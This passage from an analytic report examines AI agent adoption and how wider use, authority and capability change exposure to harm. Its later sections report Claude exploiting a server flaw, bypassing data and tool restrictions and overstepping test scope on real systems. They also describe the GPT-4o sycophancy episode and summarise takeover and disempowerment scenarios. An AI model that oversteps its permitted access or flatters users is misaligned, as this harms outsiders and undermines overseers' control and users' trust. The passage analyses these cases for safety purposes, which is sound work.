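| Pull requests that began with an agent's draft | March 2026 | 17% |
| | September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Weekly users of Codex | February 2026 | Under 1 million |
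| | Early June 2026 | Over 5 million |
| | August 2026 | About 20 million |

The project figures probably miss a lot of use, because programmers can stop agents from leaving traces. In the newer projects, changes with no sign of an agent added a median of 29 lines of code, compared with 10 in the older ones. Robbes and colleagues doubt that people started writing so much more by themselves, and suspect agents wrote many of these changes. But the newer sample included only projects that had reached at least 100 changes and 5,000 lines of code within months, which favours projects built with agents.

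People who adopt coding agents also use them heavily. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), compared with 1.5 hours of AI use among the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues. People are also giving agents larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's own records to study Codex. In a sample of users on individual plans, the share who made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A model estimated these times from the requests, so the figures don't measure whether Codex completed the work.

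Part of the growth came in a jump after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Within days, the combined weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, a new agent for office tasks, passed 8 million. But 董 reports that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work and merged Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app on the day of the model's release, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from the new model. Claude Code's growth had meanwhile slowed to 5.2% over four weeks, which 虎嗅网 attributes to Anthropic having already reached most of the developers who were easy to win over.

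### How long people let an agent work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's API to examine how much independence people give agents. In Claude Code, the researchers timed each "turn", which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that autonomy would have jumped with each new model if it depended purely on capability.

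Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If this version of the capability overhang is large, people could delegate much more work without waiting for a better model.

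The smooth trend is weak evidence for this conclusion. Users' trust may take weeks to build, as with firms' approval of new models, so a sudden improvement would show up as a gradual rise. Anthropic also improved the product daily, and it acknowledges that longer turns could reflect more ambitious tasks, while faster models would shorten turns. The results from its own staff are ambiguous too, because a doubling of the success rate may mean that the models improved, rather than that people had been underusing them.

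Changes in who uses the product can also move the figure. Suppose two turns in every thousand last more than 45 minutes, all of them from experienced users. If newcomers then double the total number of turns and none of theirs lasts that long, the share falls to one in a thousand and the 99.9th percentile drops to 45 minutes, even though nobody has changed how they work. A similar shift may explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February.

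Anthropic compares its figures with a test by METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. As Anthropic notes, the five-hour figure is not directly comparable with the 45 minutes, because it is how long a person would need, while 45 minutes is how long the model ran. Many users would also have good reason not to delegate a job that has an even chance of failing.

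Better evidence would come from an experiment that encouraged a randomly chosen group of users to delegate longer tasks to the same model. If their success rate did not fall, that would show that the overhang is real and the model can already handle longer tasks than users usually give it.

Post-training can directly affect how long a turn lasts. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model that asks more questions has shorter turns, but people may trust it more easily with difficult work.

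### Learning or self-selection

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

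Some of the difference probably comes from who becomes an experienced user. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Users this keen may have been willing to give the agent more freedom from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, and some people may have taken time to change that setting.

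Anthropic (2026) tried to separate learning from self-selection in its *Economic Index report* on "learning curves". It used conversations from February 2026, mostly from Claude.ai, its general chatbot. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points when comparing people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, country and type of use.

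Experienced users therefore did better for reasons other than choosing easier tasks, but they may not have improved with practice. Early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and those who got poor results may have left before February. A study that followed the same people from their first session, including those who quit, would largely settle whether practice improves results.

Experience doesn't always lead people to delegate more. On Claude.ai, long-standing users were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction and more likely to work through it with Claude. Programmers may delegate more as they gain experience partly because they can test the result.

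### People who are not programmers

If post-training makes coding agents easy to use, people who don't write software for a living should be able to use them. Anthropic looked at this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It used a model to infer from each transcript the user's occupation, their knowledge of the task and whether the session succeeded. The strictest measure, "verified success", required firm evidence, such as code that passed its tests or the user's confirmation that the work was done.

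In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while people with at least intermediate knowledge did so in 28% to 33%, after adjustments for the kind and value of the work. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they could say exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to follow.

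People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent seems to supply much of the coding skill while depending on the user to know what the result should be. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people often got poor results because they had not given the model the information it needed.

The small gap between occupations is less impressive than it looks, because the study inferred people's jobs, not their training, and a biologist may have been writing code for years. Lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are also unlikely to be typical, and may pick projects that suit it. The result shows that some people outside software use these agents well, but not how well their colleagues would do.

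### Other reasons software came first

Programmers had several advantages that did not depend on post-training, most obviously that they build the tools. Many of the new GitHub projects with traces of agents were AI agents or software for using them. Economists expect suppliers and users of a general-purpose technology to underinvest, but this is a smaller problem when the supplier's own staff are among the heaviest users and can fix whatever slows them down.

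Software was also a large market for AI before agents existed. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and it became the first widely adopted coding assistant based on a language model. It suggested how to continue the code a programmer was typing, which is close to what pre-training teaches a model to do. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks therefore probably contributed little to programmers' early lead in adopting AI. Better base models may have contributed to the later growth as well, since OpenAI's pre-training loss was falling unusually fast in the same months of 2026 that Codex use began to grow rapidly.

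Adopting agents in programming also requires little physical change. A team can try an agent on a copy of its code and discard the result. But existing ways of working still seem to affect adoption. New projects were more than twice as likely as older ones to show traces of agents, although programmers on both had access to the same models. This resembles how slowly existing factories electrified, though the difference would probably be smaller if the sample excluded AI projects and weren't biased towards fast-growing ones.

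Comparing programming languages might show whether automatic checks explain where people use coding agents. Robbes and colleagues point to Rust, whose extensive built-in checks give agents detailed feedback. Rust appeared in 10.5% of the newer projects that used agents, twice its share among the older ones, while Java's share fell from 3.1% to 0.7%. But Java also checks much of a program before it runs, and Shell, whose share grew most, does very little checking. Fashion and the kinds of projects people were starting could explain the pattern at least as well.

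### More code than finished software

Agents have increased how much code people write far more than how much software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

Autocomplete raised the number of recorded changes to code by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The effects also followed the timing of major model launches. This is some evidence that better models contributed to the growing use of agents, but a launch can combine a new base model with new post-training, so the timing alone can't separate their effects.

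The 180% increase in code changes led to only 30% more releases of finished software. People still had to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. The researchers estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions. At 0.25, producing more code helps only a little unless people also have more time for the remaining steps. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

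Programmers may also adopt agents before benefiting from them. Robbes and colleagues describe a trial in early 2025 in which experienced developers were 19% slower with an AI coding tool, although they believed it had made them faster. Agents have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that rapid adoption does not prove that the gains are equally large.

### Law, where results are harder to check

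The time needed to check an agent's work can decide whether it is worth using at all. Suppose a task would take a person h hours, the agent gets it right with probability p, and checking takes v hours. If checking catches every mistake and the person then redoes the failed work, delegating takes an average of:

v + (1 − p)h

This saves time only if v is less than ph. Take a five-hour task that the agent gets right half the time. A programmer who can test the result in 15 minutes spends 2.75 hours on average. A lawyer who needs three hours to read the sources behind a legal memo spends 5.5 hours, longer than writing it unaided, and should not delegate until the agent is right more than 60% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and the formula ignores the time it takes to give instructions.)

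Developers can use automatic tests to train a model that is right more often, which raises p, and customers can use them to check its work, which lowers v. Tests help in both ways, so we can't tell from software's lead whether post-training or easy checking mattered more. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other fields will follow software, and notes that the effort of checking results in law, medicine or finance could slow the growth of trust.

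The use of Codex is consistent with this possibility. Among the organisations outside OpenAI that Johnston and colleagues studied, the average engineer who used ChatGPT or Codex generated 26.8% of their output on Codex in June 2026, compared with 1.9% for the average legal worker. But Codex began as a coding tool, so legal workers might have used it less even if their work had been just as easy to check. Use by non-developers is also growing quickly from a small base. The number of non-developers using Codex in organisations grew 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

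OpenAI's own legal staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of the AI output in departments such as legal and recruiting, and within another month about 75%. Use rose even though legal work was still harder to test than code. Lawyers elsewhere could use Codex too, but OpenAI's staff also had training sessions, regular feedback, unlimited use and colleagues who knew the product well.

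Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, it would be similar wherever people had the same model. The contrast between OpenAI's lawyers and others supports this argument, and suggests that an employer can overcome much of the reluctance to use agents for work that is hard to check. The contrast does not show that the lawyers' work improved, and OpenAI has an unusually strong reason to promote its product. If other firms gave their legal teams the same training and unlimited access but use stayed low, the difficulty of checking would look like the more important obstacle.

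## How wider use changes exposure to harm

When people delegate work they cannot easily check, a model's mistakes are more likely to reach a customer, a court or a bank account. A simple expression separates the things that determine how much harm follows:

H = N × p × D(A)

H is the expected harm over a given period, N is the number of uses, p is the chance that a use ends in failure or misuse, and D is the average damage from each failure or misuse. D grows with A, the authority people give the model. For example, a chatbot that misreads a refund policy can only misinform the customer, but an agent connected to the payment system can send the money if it makes the same mistake.

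Post-training can reduce or increase harm. It can make each use less likely to cause harm by making a model more accurate and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. But if it also makes the model more useful, people will use it more, which increases their exposure to harm. Exposure can also grow because people delegate larger tasks to a model they trust, as many users of coding agents have done.

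Suppose a developer improves an assistant so that it fails a tenth as often. People then use it eight times as much and let it do more, so each failure costs five times as much. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per week | 1 million | 8 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures per week | 1,000 | 800 |
| Damage per failure | $10 | $50 |
| Expected harm per week | $10,000 | $40,000 |
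| Expected harm per use | 1 cent | half a cent |

If a new version is used eight times as often, fails a tenth as often per use, and causes five times as much harm per failure, expected harm rises fourfold (8 × 5 ÷ 10 = 4). This happens even though there are fewer failures in total and each use is half as harmful on average. A customer therefore has good reason to prefer the new version, but an insurer covering all the customers would pay out four times as much.

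The failure rate would have had to fall 40-fold to keep total harm constant. More generally, suppose each 1% fall in p leads people to raise N by m% and D by n%. For small changes, total harm falls only if m + n is less than 1. In the example, m + n is about 1.6, so better reliability increases total harm.

The expression leaves out AI's benefits, including any harm AI prevents. It is also of little use for harms that a few skilled people could cause or that could happen inside a laboratory, because these depend much less on N.

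### Small rates among many users

Even a low rate can mean a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

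| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would overstate the total, because one person can show more than one sign. The individual figures are also uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. Among a million people, it would flag 100 who have the condition and about 1,000 who do not. Missed cases would lower the estimates.

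The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Among 800 million people, many would be in distress in any given week, and some probably open ChatGPT because they already feel bad. To test for cause, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or randomly assign people to different versions of it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because lonely or unhappy people use it more.

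These figures correspond to N in the expression. They estimate how many people bring ChatGPT a problem for which a bad answer could be dangerous, and p is how often ChatGPT gives a bad answer. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to lower p, partly through further post-training. It estimates that the updated GPT-5 gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses in real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health problems, and about 80% fewer in those involving emotional reliance.

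After a 65% cut in the rate of unsatisfactory responses, the number of conversations with users in distress would have to grow almost threefold before the number of unsatisfactory responses returned to its old level. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only about 1.5-fold between October 2025 and December 2026. If the improvement lasted and the share of users in distress stayed the same, it more than offset the growth in use.

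That conclusion depends on OpenAI's own definition of a satisfactory response. Clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and a response can meet the standard without helping the user. OpenAI also changed the product, for example by sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so post-training may not account for all of the improvement.

The failure rate, p, can also depend on how heavily people use a model. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and its *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep them reliable there. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours each day adds more to N and may also face a higher p.

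OpenAI's staff had seen this kind of risk years before ChatGPT. In 2020 many users of Replika, an AI companion app that used OpenAI's technology, fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This fits the safety claim fairly well, because the hazard existed in 2020 but far more people could encounter it once hundreds of millions were using ChatGPT.

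### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Post-training a model to appeal to users can itself create a hazard. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

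OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

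A small change in the weights on reward signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal, but two points higher on user approval. If approval has 30% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer scores 0.1 points higher overall. If approval has 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. Under the preference-learning formula given earlier, with β at 0.1 and a model that starts out giving each answer half the time, the share of flattering answers would be 27% at the 30% weight and 88% at the 40% weight. OpenAI has not published the weights it uses for these signals.

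OpenAI did not catch the sycophancy in testing. Results on its standard evaluations were good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI also gave candidate versions to small groups of users, who preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. This test was very unlikely to reveal the flattery because it measured success largely by users' approval, which the training had also rewarded.

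OpenAI says some expert testers who tried HH by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about HH's sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

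Complaints began almost immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day, the company began moving all users back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The withdrawal did not fully solve the problem, because the earlier version, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. But the earlier version had also brought improvements in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI didn't want to lose. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. The cases also cannot show how common such crises are, or how many people would have had one anyway.

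OpenAI's comparison of candidate versions was close to the clean test of the adoption claim described at the start, in which people use the same product with different post-training. More people returned daily to HH, and this is good evidence that post-training can raise use without a new base model. However, OpenAI did not publish the size of the effect, and the versions may also have differed in how they used memory. In this case, the trait that attracted users was also a fault, so it raised both N and p.

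The conflict between appeal and safety continued after the withdrawal. GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### When capability comes with authority

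Firms can also increase their exposure by giving better models more access. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its expected profit is:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαa(θ) − d

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is the firm's readiness to use it, and λ measures how costly a security breach is. The terms (θ + μ)α − α²/2 are the value of AI minus the cost of fitting it into the firm. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment α and falls with security spending d. The damage from a breach is λαa(θ), where a(θ) is the authority the firm gives to a system of capability θ.

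Choi's main version sets a(θ) = θ, so authority rises in step with capability. This is meant to describe firms that need to give capable systems broad access to get the most from them, but whose controls have not kept up. If λθ is above 1, security spending is worthwhile and the most profitable level of deployment is:

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A rise in θ, the AI's capability, makes AI more productive, but it also raises the cost of breaches and of preventing them. If λ is above 1, the firm deploys less AI as θ rises until θ reaches λ, and then deploys more again. Choi calls this the deployment paradox.

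For healthcare, Choi sets λ at 2, because a data breach there costs about twice the average across industries. The table applies the formulas to that case, with μ also at 2. The units are arbitrary, and the probabilities cover only the additional exposure from AI.

| Capability (θ) | Deployment (α) | Chance of a breach | Damage if a breach occurs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 71% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
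| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 35% | 10.7 | 3.8 |

As capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm spends more on security and the chance of a breach halves. But expected loss more than doubles, because each breach does much more damage.

The paradox disappears if authority does not rise with capability, so that a(θ) is constant. A firm could do this by limiting each system to the data and actions its task requires. The paradox also disappears if λ is at or below 1, because breaches are then mild enough that the productivity gain outweighs them at every level of capability.

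But limiting authority does not necessarily reduce total losses. Suppose the healthcare firm keeps authority at the level it had when θ was 1. When capability reaches 4, the expected loss per unit of deployment is still 1.4, compared with 2.8 if authority had risen too. But AI is now so profitable that the firm deploys 4.2 units instead of 1.3, and its total expected loss is 5.9 instead of 3.8. The firm still gains a great deal from the controls because its profit is almost ten times higher, but people who bear losses from breaches without sharing the profit might be worse off.

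Choi also considers losses that fall on customers, business partners and other outsiders. If these are 1.5 times the healthcare firm's own losses and θ is 2, the firm still chooses a deployment level of 1. A regulator who could limit deployment, but not improve the firm's security, would do best to allow none.

Some evidence supports the assumption that controls lag behind. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. But Choi acknowledges that such surveys do not show whether more capable systems receive more authority. The model also leaves out attackers who adapt, AI that improves a firm's defences, and competitors who might push a firm to deploy more than it would like. It shows how better AI could raise risk and slow adoption, but not how often this happens. Breaches in finance are expensive, but the industry ranks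 high in Ramp's records, which suggests that the expense doesn't prevent firms from buying AI.

### Incidents compared with use

Reported incidents have risen as AI has spread. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of harm or near harm, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news, and its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

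The increase continued in 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* covers 101 entries added to the AI Incident Database from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). Later editions cover 108 from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, February 2026) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, August 2026). Some of these incidents happened before the period in which editors added them.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that incident counts can rise because AI does more harm per use, because people use it more, or because more incidents get reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that the two databases probably rely on many of the same news sources, so they don't provide independent confirmation of a trend.

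News coverage distorts incident data in other ways. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a single event for journalists to report. Reporting habits can also change. The OECD (2025) notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

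Self-driving cars are an unusually good case for measuring risk because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and records the miles they drive. Chatbots and agents have no equivalent of either figure. Abraham and colleagues concluded that, even with these records, statistical models alone could not determine the level of risk from the incident database, and they recommended that experts interpret the results.

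In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated incidents per unit of use for advanced AI systems. Their incident index combines database entries, lawsuits and companies' reports of misuse, and their usage index combines user numbers, the amount of text generated and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents therefore rose about fourfold and use about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

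The measured fall in harm relative to use depends heavily on the comparison. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending on AI models rose 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell by 91%. The researchers also compared OpenAI's moderation actions with the number of ChatGPT messages, and that ratio fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The second comparison has the advantage of using one company's data, but better detection can increase moderation actions even if users behave no worse.

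A fall in reporting could also explain the drop in reported incidents per use. If databases captured 10% of incidents in 2023 but only 2% in 2025, reported incidents per use would fall by 80% even if the true rate stayed the same. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI has become more routine, and they caution that three years of data are too few to establish a trend. Trout's company sells AI insurance, but that business would benefit more from the paper's warnings about rising losses than from a falling incident rate.

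In a survey by Stanford and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. But among those that reported one, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures may leave out incidents that organisations didn't notice or preferred not to disclose.

Damage per incident is even harder to measure, but the worst known cases have become more serious. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were bringing wrongful death cases against AI companies. Trout and colleagues see signs that the largest possible losses are growing.

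With more failures, the worst one would tend to be more severe even if the average damage per failure stayed the same. If one failure in a million is fatal, 100,000 failures have about a 10% chance of including a death, while 2 million have about an 86% chance. The growing authority of agents is a stronger reason to expect more damage per failure, but nobody has good figures for the average. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-assisted crime remain limited.

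Reported incidents per use therefore probably fell between 2023 and 2025, but it is unclear whether harm per use did. If Trout and colleagues' figure of an 80% fall is right, average damage per incident would have had to rise fivefold to keep harm per use level. Total harm has probably risen, because incidents quadrupled and there is no sign that average damage fell by the three-quarters needed to offset that.

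## Risks that do not depend on wide use

Multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate and the average damage is a good way to estimate harms that build up over millions of conversations, but a poor way to estimate the risk that one person with a capable system does enormous damage. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the danger barely changes when another hundred million people start using it for everyday tasks. This is the most serious objection to the safety claim, because such harms could be among the largest and could arrive long before wide use.

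### What makes a risk grow

The harm from bad answers to people in distress grows with the number of users. The harm from an agent's mistakes grows with the authority people give the agent, even if only one firm uses it. Other risks grow with peak capability, meaning the hardest harmful task a model makes possible for anyone with access to it.

A different formula suits risks that grow with peak capability. Suppose 1,000 people would like to carry out a particular attack, a share s of them could get enough help from a model to attempt it, and each attempt has an independent chance q of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

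1 − (1 − q)^(1,000s)

In an invented example where s is 0.1% and q is 5%, only one person can make the attempt, and the chance of a successful attack is 5%. The formula does not include the number of ordinary users.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) sort extreme risks by whether they begin with an AI system that pursues the wrong objective, people who misuse one, failures inside organisations, or competition that encourages unsafe deployment. They point out that people can cause severe harm by misusing a system with little autonomy, so limiting a model's authority would not prevent that harm. But they also describe how people could gradually hand over so many decisions that humanity permanently loses its influence over the future. That would require wide use, so even some of the most extreme risks fit the safety claim. Their analysis is conceptual, and they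 do not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects payments, passwords and private messages with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at both companies found them while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. Newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

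The findings prompted a costly response before any customer could use the models. The companies told the US government, which cited the discoveries on 2 December when it urged organisations to move to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Although the precaution is expensive, the companies reported no attack. Harm would require someone else to find or learn about the weaknesses before organisations had switched. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Because two of the companies found weaknesses separately, it is more plausible that a third could, although both may have used similar methods and looked in similar places.

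Post-training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers limited protection against this kind of risk. Once someone has made a mathematical discovery, it can spread without the model, so an attacker with a leaked copy of it would never need to send the model a request. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from working out how much time passed between discovery and warning.

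Progress in this area seems to have been fast. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. The attacks did not affect systems in use. The joint statement came just over four months later.

### Unintended actions in Anthropic's own testing and use

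A model can also affect outsiders while its developer is testing it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

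Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far minimal. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the company withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

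Anthropic regards these cases as much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. One incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Harm can therefore occur months before anyone notices it.

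In another set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and set it a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, since few customers ask an unprotected model to break into something. But 43 runs were enough to affect outsiders, because the model had the necessary skills and internet access.

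### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, including flaws the software's developers did not know about. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to withhold the model.

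Instead, Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to fix such flaws before attackers had similar models.

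OpenAI later took a similar approach. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the broad release of its Astra model in September, it initially limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Both companies evidently thought a model could be dangerous before it had many users.

But Anthropic was worried about access as well as capability, specifically what attackers could do if the model were broadly available. The capability already existed in February, but Anthropic could still control when to release the model. For misuse by outsiders, the release date matters more than the date the capability appeared, unless someone steals the model first.

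Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model. In Fable 5, the public version, safeguards pass queries on some sensitive topics to an older model. They activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes catch harmless requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. A developer can therefore put a model into wide use without making its most dangerous abilities widely available. This works only if users can't get around the safeguards, and wide use gives more people a chance to try.

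It is unclear how much harm the delay prevented. That depends on how many flaws organisations fixed before attackers obtained comparable tools. Anthropic warned that the defensive work might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

### Why usability still matters

A defender of the safety claim can reply that a dangerous capability matters more when it is easy to use. In the example above, only one of the 1,000 would-be attackers could get enough help from the model. If the model became easier to use and s rose to 2%, 20 people could make the attempt, and the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 5% to 64%. If the 19 newcomers were only half as likely to succeed as the first person, the chance would still be 41%.

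Something like this seems to be happening in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws have "all dropped dramatically". Mythos Preview found software flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. When a model can do the whole task by itself, an ordinary user may get almost as much from it as an expert, and the difference between usability and raw capability largely disappears.

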